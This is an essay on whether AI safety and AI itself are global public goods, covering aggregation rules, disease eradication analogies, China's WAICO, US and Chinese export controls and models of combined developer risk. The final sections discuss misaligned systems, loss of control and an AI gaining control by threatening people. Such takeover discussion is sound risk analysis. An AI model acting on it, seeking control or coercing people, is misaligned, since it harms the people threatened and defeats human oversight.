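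Only Afghanistan and Pakistan still have endemic wild polio, and neither is safe until both eliminate the virus. Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025, down from an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). But Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan.

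Polio is also harder to find than smallpox. In Sudan, one type of the virus circulated undetected for more than three years. The cheap oral vaccine also contains a live virus that occasionally becomes dangerous again and causes outbreaks. In a WHO model, the chance of an outbreak within two years of stopping the oral vaccine was more than 60 per cent.

This weakens the financial case for eradication, because most of the savings come from ending vaccination. In 2004 Barrett estimated that the United States would save about $230 million a year if vaccination stopped, enough to justify paying for eradication by itself. He and his co-authors later judged that vaccination would probably have to continue, and that the economics were far less favourable than for smallpox.

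Incentives also fade as a campaign nears its end. *Towards the endgame and beyond* explains that people have less reason to get vaccinated when infection is rare, and that poor countries may have more urgent problems. During the smallpox campaign, Ethiopia was far more worried about famine than about a mild form of the disease. The weakest-link rule correctly identifies which countries can hold up eradication, but its simple version, in which every country wants to match the others, doesn't describe the last few countries well.

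### How a pandemic changes from one rule to another

The rule can also change as work on a single disease progresses. Discovering a vaccine is close to best-shot, since one successful formula can serve the whole world. The knowledge behind the vaccine is a public good, but the doses are private goods, because each protects one person and a manufacturer or government can withhold them.

While a disease is spreading, containment looks more like a weaker-link good. *The Corona-Pandemic* argues that a country that relaxes its measures and causes an outbreak puts all the others at risk. The others can still partly protect themselves through vaccination and border controls. If the aim becomes eradication, the strict weakest-link rule applies, and success depends on the last country to stop transmission. By then, a laboratory that made the decisive contribution at the first stage may have almost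 no influence.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement tries to connect these stages. WHO's members adopted the legally binding text on 20 May 2025 but left an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing unfinished. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Both sides can withhold something, which gives them more leverage than contributors to a pure public good have.

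In September 2026 negotiators were still deciding which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how to set up its advisory group (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The members now aim to have the annex ready for their annual assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

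### Prestige, security and aid

The best-shot rule predicts who paid for asteroid defence better than it predicts when they paid. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* links two early increases, from $3.8 million to $20 million and then to $40 million, to changes in NASA's plans for human spaceflight, which now included near-Earth asteroids. The threat from asteroids had not changed, so the prestige of sending astronauts to new places probably explains the timing better than the value of protecting the world. Security could become another motive. David, a columnist for Space.com, describes a debate over giving asteroid defence to the US Space Force, whose budget has grown while NASA's is uncertain.

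Aid and private donations helped fund disease eradication where national self-interest gave governments too little reason to pay. Rotary International and other foundations paid part of the cost of the polio campaign and lobbied governments to pay more, whereas the smallpox campaign had no such lobby. Guinea worm is a clearer case, because the parasite lives only in poor, rural parts of the tropics and rich countries save nothing by eradicating it. Donors acting only in their own interest would have left the affected countries to pay, but a campaign that relied on development aid had cut cases by 99 per cent from their 1986 level by the time Miller and colleagues reviewed it.

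## Which good is meant when AI safety is called a global public good?

Asteroid defence aims to make an asteroid miss Earth, and smallpox eradication aimed to end smallpox infections, but people who call AI safety a global public good do not all have the same result in mind. Some mean a world without AI catastrophes, while others mean the research, tests or regulations that might help bring it about. Several of these are not public goods in the economist's sense.

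### Six candidates

Each candidate must be non-rival and non-excludable. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives the usual practical test for non-excludability, which is that excluding people would be prohibitively costly. A good doesn't pass this test just because people could share it if they wanted to.

| Candidate | Does one user leave less for others? | Could someone withhold it? |
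|---|---|---|
| A world free of AI catastrophe | No | Hardly, if the catastrophe would be global |
| Safe individual systems | Yes, when computing power is short | Yes, a developer can refuse customers |
| Safety knowledge | No | Yes, a company can keep a method secret |
| Testing and verification tools | Software no, expert testers yes | Yes, the owner can refuse a licence |
| Governance capability | Written rules no, trained officials yes | Yes, a state can train only its allies' officials |
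| Human agency | No | Not humanity's control over AI, but a person's right to a human decision, yes |

A world free of AI catastrophe most clearly passes both tests. If precautions stop an AI system from escaping human control and causing a global disaster, they also save people in countries that spent nothing on them. Protection from smaller dangers is less clear-cut. *Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes the technology expert Samm Sacks as saying that "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". Fixing a flaw in widely used software can protect foreigners too, but whoever finds the flaw can send the fix to allies first and leave everyone else exposed for a while.

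A safe individual system is an impure public good. If a model reliably refuses to help build a weapon, it protects people who have never used it, much as good brakes protect pedestrians as well as the driver. But the developer decides who can use the model.

Safety knowledge is non-rival, since any number of developers can use the same method for detecting deception in a model, but secrecy can keep them from learning about it. Blomquist and colleagues expect such secrecy to be temporary, partly because safety researchers have traditionally published their work openly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that some safety advances give little competitive edge, so rivals can share them, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety. The same reasoning suggests that companies will keep secret the advances that also make their systems more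 capable.

Governments can also treat safety knowledge as a club good. In a statement from the AI Seoul Summit (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024), ten countries and the European Union, but not China, supported cooperation on the science of AI safety based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Reciprocity suggests that a country with nothing to offer may get nothing, at least until a member publishes what it has learned.

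Only some testing resources are public goods. At a forum Concordia AI hosted in Shanghai in July 2024, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology said that third-party testers provide a public good that can lower the industry's safety costs. That is true of a free toolkit such as Singapore's open-source AI Verify, but testers can examine only so many models at once. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers can then train their models on the questions. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes a planned "Trusted AI Commons" for technical resources and best practices, but it is voluntary, so contributors could stop sharing.

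Governance capability means the ability to write good rules, enforce them and respond when something goes wrong. One country can copy another's rules without leaving the other country worse off, but an experienced inspector cannot work in two places at once. The capability can also disappear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 order that required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the US government, a requirement that ended after a change of administration.

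Human agency can mean two things. One is that humanity as a whole keeps control over AI, which benefits everyone and is close to the absence of catastrophe. The other is that a person can have a human decide her loan application or asylum claim. A government can grant this to its own citizens and refuse it to others.

### Who means which

In 2024 four groups used the phrase within about three months, each in its own way.

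The best-known use of the term comes from the third International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brought Chinese and Western scientists to Venice that September. They included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints their statement at length. The scientists warned that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and wrote that because these risks are global, it is necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good".

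Blomquist and colleagues interpret this as a claim about technical measures, with safety protocols as the public good. The wording better fits safety as an outcome. The scientists call safety a public good because everyone shares the danger, and they present the technical measures as ways to reduce it. They wanted states to prepare jointly for emergencies and to require developers to show that their systems are safe. They also proposed funds for independent research on safety and verification, which would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development.

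Two weeks later, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) after a meeting at the United Nations. Blomquist and colleagues classify its public good as scientific knowledge, and its title and commitment to open science support that classification. But the phrase "global public good" occurs only once in the text, in the heading "Fostering AI as a global public good", where it refers to AI itself rather than to safety or knowledge. GZERO Media interpreted it the same way in *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*.

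The Chinese working report *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, by Wang, Jia, Zhao and colleagues, had already appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the public good in that report is governance capability, and safety is one aim of governance, alongside reliability and fairness. This account is more trustworthy because Jia and Zhao also co-wrote the Blomquist paper. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has a similar emphasis and recommends that the United Nations coordinate existing institutions and strengthen their ability to carry out decisions.

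The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI used "global public good" to mean pooled scientific knowledge in its September 2024 report. Blomquist and colleagues find several other public goods in that report, including standards and institutional capacity.

They bring these uses together in a table of seven framings, shortened here. The last three came from a workshop in December 2024.

| Framing | Core good | Grounds for calling it non-excludable |
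|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Safe and controllable AI systems | Countries can share standards; the benefits cross borders |
| Scientific understanding | Shared knowledge of capabilities and risks | Knowledge can be open to everyone |
| Governance capabilities | Effective governance systems | Countries can learn from one another's policies |
| Development infrastructure | Fair capacity to develop AI | Basic capabilities available to all |
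| Human agency | Autonomy and dignity | Effects on agency reach everyone |
| Safety knowledge commons | Collective safety expertise | Safety insights benefit everyone |
| Beneficial AI systems | AI that serves humanity | Basic benefits available to all |

Most of the entries in the last column would not count as public goods in the economist's sense. Knowledge that can be open to everyone can also be kept secret, and "available to all" describes a goal, since many people have no such access today. In economics, "public good" describes something people cannot withhold, while in political statements it often means something they ought not to withhold. The second meaning may be a good reason to publish safety research, but it doesn't imply that anyone will free-ride on it.

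### The good and the tools for providing it

Blomquist and colleagues avoid much of this confusion by separating the core good from the tools that help provide it. In climate policy, for instance, the good is a stable environment, and agreements to cut emissions are a tool. In AI safety, the benefits of a sound safety framework may reach everyone even though the technical standards or expertise behind it are rival or excludable. If a company uses a safety technique but keeps it secret, others can't use that tool, but they still benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe.

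They leave open whether knowledge is a good in its own right or a tool, as medical knowledge is for public health. It can be both. A published safety method is a public good because anyone can use it, and it is also a means to a safer world. But whether the world becomes safer depends on what developers do with the method.

This difference affects which aggregation technology applies. Suppose three developers publish safety methods with a quality of 3, 6 and 9. Everyone can use the best one, so the world's safety knowledge is 9, as under the best-shot rule. Now suppose that the safety of each developer's system equals the quality of the best method multiplied by the share of that method the developer applies. Two developers apply all of it and the third applies a fifth, so their systems' safety levels are 9, 9 and 1.8. If any one system could cause a global catastrophe, the weakest-link rule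 applies and the world's protection is 1.8.

A breakthrough that doubled the quality of the best method to 18 would raise that protection only to 3.6, whereas getting the third developer to apply the existing method in full would raise it to 9. Someone who thinks of AI safety as knowledge would therefore be right to give money to the best laboratory, while someone who thinks of it as the absence of catastrophe would be right to start with the careless third developer.

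Choosing a rule requires knowing which good is meant, but that is not always enough. If only the most capable system could cause a catastrophe, and the hurried developer was far behind, protection in the example would be 9, not 1.8. Similarly, knowledge may not follow the best-shot rule if progress comes from many small findings that add up. Blomquist and colleagues therefore suggest different rules for different components of safety work.

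### Does "safety" mean the same thing everywhere?

Anomaly's objection that people disagree about some supposed public goods also applies to AI safety. The Chinese term covers both safety and security, and in 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project described how broadly it can be applied. That March, China's internet regulator released standards that list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must maintain at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, tests whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

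Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none, and the third named some but also promoted government initiatives. The sample is small, but the answers fit the standards. Other countries gain nothing from this kind of safety, and many of their citizens would call it censorship.

One reply is that governments can disagree about the whole list and still share its most important items. Concordia AI considers perceptions of AI risk around the world "fundamentally compatible", though institutions in each region influence which risks get the most attention. Colville agrees that some of the 31 risks match international standards. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) records that the Venice meeting worked on enforcing red lines from an earlier meeting in Beijing. The red lines prohibit,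 among other things, AI that replicates itself autonomously or helps people build weapons of mass destruction. This agreement shows that scientists from both sides can define a common danger, though they were not speaking for their governments.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a co-author of the Blomquist paper, has argued that the United States and China need not begin with an agreement between leaders. At the Shanghai forum he recommended "safety in parallel", in which experts from the two countries first compare best practices. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he still calls this approach modest and pragmatic but vital. It can work without a shared definition, as long as both countries' measures cover the dangers that could cross borders.

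A country's total effort on "AI safety" is therefore a poor measure of what it contributes to the rest of the world. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue. Other countries will benefit from that shift if it means more tests for dangerous capabilities, but not if it means stricter political filtering.

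### Responsibility and rights

Blomquist and colleagues raise two further objections to the framing they examine. The first is that it could dilute responsibility. It is reasonable to expect the leading developers and states to make their systems safe, and a call for everyone to contribute could let them pass part of that job to others. The second is that it is somewhat odd to count a company's precautions against harming others as a contribution to the world, just as it would be odd to say that a factory makes a donation to the people downstream when it stops poisoning their river.

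But the fact that everyone benefits from a public good does not determine who should pay for it. Clean air is a public good, and a government can still make polluters pay to clean it. The Venice scientists took the same view of AI. They wanted frontier developers to prove to their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines, and states to require independent audits before release. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024) likewise holds that no country can manage AI safety alone, but that more advanced countries have to address the risks sooner.

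Blomquist and colleagues suggest building up from national and regional rules, so it stays clear who must do what. Nuclear safety developed this way when the Three Mile Island accident led first to reforms in the United States and later contributed to international standards. Their research agenda includes the open question of how the phrase "global public good" affects the behaviour of companies and governments.

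The other objection is that the framing treats a question of rights as one of market failure. Nivedita Saksena made this argument about COVID-19 vaccines, and Blomquist and colleagues extend it to AI. If the only problem is that markets supply too little safety, the state's job is to correct the market, and nobody has to ask why some people lack access or protection. For example, a woman whom a biased hiring program unfairly rejects has a complaint even if the program benefits society overall.

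Supporters of the framing can answer that it leaves room for rights. The only point in the Manhattan Declaration that mentions a global public good also calls for "safeguarding human rights, privacy, fairness, and dignity for all". The economic theory also doesn't limit the state to assisting markets, since it covers goods that governments provide themselves, such as national defence. But the theory is a way of adding up benefits, not of judging whether anyone has been wronged, and many protections of individual rights are not global public goods. A country that bans a discriminatory hiring program protects only its own job applicants, so the case for the ban has to rest on their rights.

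## Is AI itself a global public good?

The Manhattan Declaration used the phrase "global public good" for AI itself, not AI safety. The Chinese government has made the same claim since 2025, usually to argue that every country should be able to build and use AI. Some parts of AI fit the economist's definition of a public good, such as published models, which anyone can copy without leaving less for others. Chips do not fit it, because two people cannot both have full use of the same one.

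### How China's wording changed

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in October 2023, discusses access to AI in terms of rights and does not use the phrase "public good". It calls for all countries, regardless of their size or political system, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold other countries back. This complaint was clearly aimed at the United States, which had begun restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier.

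In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution proposed by China on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. Joining the consensus was easy because a resolution of this kind doesn't oblige any state to share anything.

The "public good" wording came a year later, on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should become an international public good (CGTN, 2025). The conference issued a plan the same day. The official English version, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) on the Chinese foreign ministry's website, says AI is "an international public good that benefits humanity". An unofficial translation of the Chinese text, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says "can also be" instead of "is". Foreign ministry spokesman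 Guo Jiakun used the stronger version when he discussed the plan, saying that "artificial intelligence is a global public good" (KBC, *Toward a Shared Future*).

The claim that AI "is" a global public good was false of many leading models in 2025, because their developers sold access and could refuse customers. The claim that AI "can be" one is true of any model whose owner decides to publish it, and the claim that it "should become" one sets a goal.

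President Xi Jinping used a more careful phrase at the same conference in July 2026, saying China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). The phrase refers to things China supplies rather than to AI as a whole. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather warning system called MAZU for 30 countries.

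Few of these are public goods in the strict sense. A training place is a private good, because China chooses who gets it and nobody else can then take it. If 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each would get seven or eight a year. China also decides which governments receive MAZU. But once a government broadcasts a storm warning, everyone in the storm's path can benefit, so MAZU can provide a public good within each country that has it.

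### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed an international organisation for AI in his 2025 speech. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at the end of that month.

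The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is still being set up. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. Three days later, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. The ministry was still working to get the organisation running and wanted it to focus on practical cooperation with developing countries (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

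In 2023 China supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. But WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

Guterres told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, welcomed China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Both were talking about influence over AI, not access to it. A country could have a vote in WAICO without owning any advanced chips, or own many and not join.

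### What the United Nations and the United States offer

The UN's own texts use "global public good" more narrowly than China's do. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's advisory body, applied the term to pooled scientific knowledge. It also recommended a global fund for AI to help countries that lack computing power and other essentials. These countries would need that help even if every developer published its models.

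In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN members counted open AI models among "digital public goods", along with open-source software and open data. They required such goods to meet conditions that include respecting privacy and doing no harm. A downloadable model that criminals can use to write malware may fail that test, but it still meets the economist's definition of a public good because it is non-rival and nobody can keep people from using it.

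The United States has treated AI mainly as a national advantage. President Donald Trump announced an AI plan a few days before Li's speech in July 2025. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) describes it as a low-regulation strategy aimed at cementing American dominance. The plan proposed exporting American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

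Neither statement means that other countries should go without AI. The United States wants to sell them a great deal of it, but on its own terms and to partners it chooses. Economists would call AI supplied this way a club good.

### Which parts of AI meet the definition

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. If the developer keeps them secret, people can use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the developer can cut off their access.

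| Part of AI | Does one user leave less for others? | Can someone withhold it? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No | No, once enough people hold copies | Public |
| Secret weights | No | Yes | Club |
| Online access to a model | Only when computing power is short | Yes | Club |
| Chips and electricity | Yes | Yes | Private |

Published weights are the strongest example in support of the Chinese claim, but people want weights so they can run the model, and that takes computing power. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it in memory requires at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. Serving a whole country would require far more chips. A model with eight billion weights needs only about 8 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop.

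In practice, small open-weight models come much closer to being public goods than large ones do. A hospital in a country with few chips can download a trillion-weight model for free but still be unable to run it. It could rent computing power abroad, but the company that owns the chips could refuse to serve it, just as the developer of a closed model could.

Licences can also limit who may use published weights. They constrain hospitals and large companies that fear lawsuits, but do little to stop someone who downloads the file anonymously. An open-weight model is a public good for the people who can run it if the licence allows them to and there are too many copies to recall.

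This holds only for versions that the developer has already released. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes two reasons why Chinese companies might stop publishing new versions. Training the best models keeps getting more expensive, which makes it tempting to charge for them, and more powerful models are riskier to release. A country that relies on open models could keep using last year's version indefinitely but might never get the next one.

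### Export controls as exclusion

Blomquist and colleagues recognized early that governments could undermine the claim that AI is a global public good. They noted that American moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology created ways to exclude countries and could divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". The events of 2026 show this more clearly.

In June the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". The government cited national security, and Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*). The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s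 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Closed models are excludable, since one letter was enough to make Anthropic halt access. Excluding only some people was harder, because Anthropic would have had to sort its customers by nationality, and it decided that shutting everyone out was safer. Rich countries lost access along with poor ones, and the headline of Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the halt a "wake-up call".

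China has also been moving towards restricting foreign access to its AI. In July its authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

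These exemptions fit the economics well. A company that serves a model to foreigners online keeps the weights and can end the service later, so the state loses no control by allowing this. The state already has no control over weights that are public. The proposal therefore focuses on cases where a club good is about to become a public good or come under foreign control.

The registration requirement hasn't ended open releases. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to publish models and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But a company that must register before publishing needs at least the state's acquiescence, which falls short of the "equal rights" of 2023.

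Chips are easier to withhold than models because they can't be downloaded. According to AsiaOne, American controls on advanced chips help keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of their Chinese rivals, though the rivals are finding workarounds.

### The case for wider access

The best economic argument for sharing AI with poorer countries requires only that AI be non-rival, not that it be a public good. Suppose a model for diagnosing crop diseases already exists. A farmer in Ethiopia would gain $20 a year from it, and running it for her costs $1. If the owner charges $30, she goes without, and the world loses $19 with no gain to anyone.

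The owner can answer that if every user paid only the running cost, companies could not recover the cost of training models and would train fewer of them. The same problem arises with medicines, where governments and companies have partly solved it with public funding and lower prices in poor countries. Both remedies could work for AI. The farmer's case is also weaker when chips are scarce, because her use of the model may then displace someone else's.

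Many governments have a simpler worry, that they will be left out altogether. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks China's promise to protect developing countries from exclusion probably carries more weight in places without a leading AI company, which is most of the world. According to Schaefer, Xi is betting that WAICO will appeal to countries that can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules made in institutions they didn't build. She considers the offer more attractive than most. China's action plan of July 2026 addresses some of these countries' practical needs, with measures on data, access to computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Computing power is the most important, because it is the one countries can't copy for themselves.

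### The charge of branding

Critics suspect that China calls AI a "public good" to gain influence. Schaefer sees WAICO as a way to compete with the United States over global governance and to steer developing countries towards China's "stack", the combination of chips, models and software that work together. She considers the popularity of Chinese open models a rare opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. Costigan doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building its own language model to rely less on Chinese data and models, an effort Beijing would be unlikely to support.

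Good evidence supports the charge. Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models in the same month that Xi praised openness in Shanghai. American policy is open to a similar charge, since selling allies a complete package of chips, models and software also makes them dependent.

But a self-interested motive does not stop something from being a public good, and the theory of public goods explains why such motives are useful. Suppose training an open model costs $500 million and the model is worth $50 million to each of 100 countries. The total benefit is ten times the cost, yet no country would pay for the model alone. Each would rather wait for another to publish one, because everyone can use the best model available, much as under the best-shot rule. But a government or company that also expects influence, customers or prestige from the release may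 be willing to pay. The model is then an impure public good, and it might not exist without the private benefit.

Other countries can learn more from the terms of the offer than from the motive behind it. A ministry that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, while one that relies on a Chinese cloud service cannot. A ministry between these two cases may still depend on China because its engineers know only Chinese tools and its chips need Chinese repairs. Countries can limit this dependence by insisting on weights they can keep and software that runs on chips from more than one maker.

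Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries sign up before she believes that WAICO is making progress, and notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have had little success. The claim that AI is a global public good will face a harder test if Chinese models take the lead, because publishing the best model in the world would give away an advantage. Publishing one that trails its American rivals wins users and gives up little.

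### When wider access conflicts with safety

Nobody can keep a criminal from using a published model either. As AI comes closer to being a public good, its hazards can spread further, and one careless user may be enough to cause serious harm. Chinese leaders have acknowledged part of this problem. *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025) reports that Li named the proliferation of AI as a risk in the same 2025 speech in which he promoted open source. Xi referred to losing control of AI in particular in his 2026 speech, and Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes this is his first known reference to that risk.

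The two aims can clash. Suppose a country gains 100 from access to a powerful model, but its access imposes an expected harm of 1 on each of the world's roughly 190 countries. The country would accept, because it bears only 1 of the harm, but the total harm of 190 exceeds the gain. If the harm to each country were 0.1 instead, the total would be only 19, and refusing access would forgo a large net benefit. Whether to allow access therefore depends on the model, and no single rule about openness can be right for both a crop-disease classifier and a system that can hack power stations.

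Both governments have used this reasoning to justify exclusion. China's commerce ministry says its proposed controls are partly meant to stop the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. But the same restriction can protect the public from a dangerous model or protect a national lead, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose it serves. Arcesati makes this point about China, where talk of export controls could reflect concern about safety or about leaking know-how. Xi himself warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

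Sharing only safety methods would avoid part of the conflict, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety is hard to separate from capabilities. Some safety work also makes AI more capable, and some requires advanced AI. They add that safety requirements should not unduly keep poorer countries from using AI to reduce poverty. A requirement that only a rich company can afford to meet could have that effect.

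Cheap or free online access is a possible compromise. A developer can offer a model to clinics and schools around the world and still cut off anyone who misuses it. The weakness is that users depend on access that someone else can cut off, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026. Open weights remove that weakness, but a developer that publishes them and then finds a dangerous ability cannot get the copies back. Holding the model back for six months of testing means losing six months of benefits, but the developer can still publish it afterwards.

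## Can one careless developer undo everyone else's safety?

In the weakest-link case for AI safety, the least careful developer sets the level of protection for everyone. For example, a criminal who has downloaded a dangerous model can use it however well other companies guard theirs. Blomquist and colleagues argue more broadly that unsafe AI development anywhere could create risks for everyone, much as a disease can arise in one country and spread to others. The weakest-link rule would therefore favour putting basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every country where people develop or deploy AI.

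The case depends on several actors being able to build a dangerous system. If only one company could, it wouldn't matter how careless the others were. The harm also has to cross borders. A faulty program for scheduling operations may hurt a hospital's patients, but it doesn't threaten other countries. Finally, defenders must be unable to contain the harm. If they can, other countries are like Brooks's islander, who stays dry behind his own wall whatever his neighbour does.

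### How separate risks add up

Suppose five developers each build a powerful AI system. Four each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the fifth, a careless developer, has a 20 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe is 0.98⁴ × 0.80, or about 74 per cent, so the total risk is about 26 per cent.

The careless developer accounts for most of this risk, but this is still a summation problem, like soot in the city's air, rather than a weakest-link one. Independent risks add up once each probability p is converted into a hazard, h = −ln(1 − p). The careful developers have a hazard of about 0.020 each and the careless one has 0.223, for a total of 0.304, so the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.304), which is again 26 per cent. Reducing the total hazard by a given amount helps equally whoever does it. If one careful developer cuts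 its risk from 2 per cent to 1, the total risk falls by about 0.75 percentage points, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule it wouldn't fall at all.

A strict weakest link requires a further assumption, for example that every developer's risk depends on the same unknown, such as how hard it is to align a very capable system. Each developer's precautions work up to some level of difficulty and fail beyond it. Whenever a careful developer's precautions fail, the careless developer's fail too, so the total risk equals the largest single risk.

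| | Total risk if the risks are independent | Total risk if all depend on one unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers at 2%, one at 20% | 26% | 20% |
| The careless developer cuts its risk to 2% | 10% | 2% |
| The four careful developers cut theirs to zero | 20% | 20% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns, since developers train their systems in similar ways but each also makes its own mistakes. In both columns, improving the careless developer does far more good than perfecting the other four. Extra effort by the careful developers helps in only one column.

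One developer's carelessness can also weaken the others' incentives, even when the risks are independent. If all the others were at 2 per cent, a careful developer's one-point cut would lower the total risk by 0.92 points. With one rival at 20 per cent, the same cut would lower it by 0.75 points, and with one at 90 per cent by only 0.09, because the catastrophe would probably happen anyway. So independent risks start to resemble a weakest-link problem when one developer is almost certain to cause a disaster, but at 20 per cent they are still far from one.

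### Drawing from an urn

If every developer adds some risk, it might be safer to have fewer of them. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024) considered whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their best guess was that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

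The researcher Aaron Scher replied that they had missed an important argument for merging. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. Each additional project is another draw. If each draw carries a 5 per cent risk of producing a misaligned system, the risk of getting at least one is about 10 per cent with two projects and 26 per cent with six. More projects would raise the total risk even without a race, though a race would make it worse because developers in a hurry take less care.

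This argument favors fewer projects only if a bad draw does more harm than a good draw can prevent. Scher thinks it does, because he expects attackers to beat defenders with similar resources. People are easy to kill, and an AI system might gain control just by threatening a few of them. Terrorists often succeed, and engineered diseases seem easier to spread than to stop. He thinks an aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one wouldn't make people much safer. He would like a single, tightly controlled process in which developers inspect each system carefully, use the aligned ones to learn how to make later ones safer, and build another only when they are confident in it.

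Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that going from one project to two or three might not be bad on balance. She worried more about a lone misaligned system than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Scher had argued in effect that "one bad apple spoils the bunch", but Davidson thought it was also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch", because a single responsible company could find and share an alignment method that works for very capable systems. It could also produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, or show that a company can work safely and still make money.

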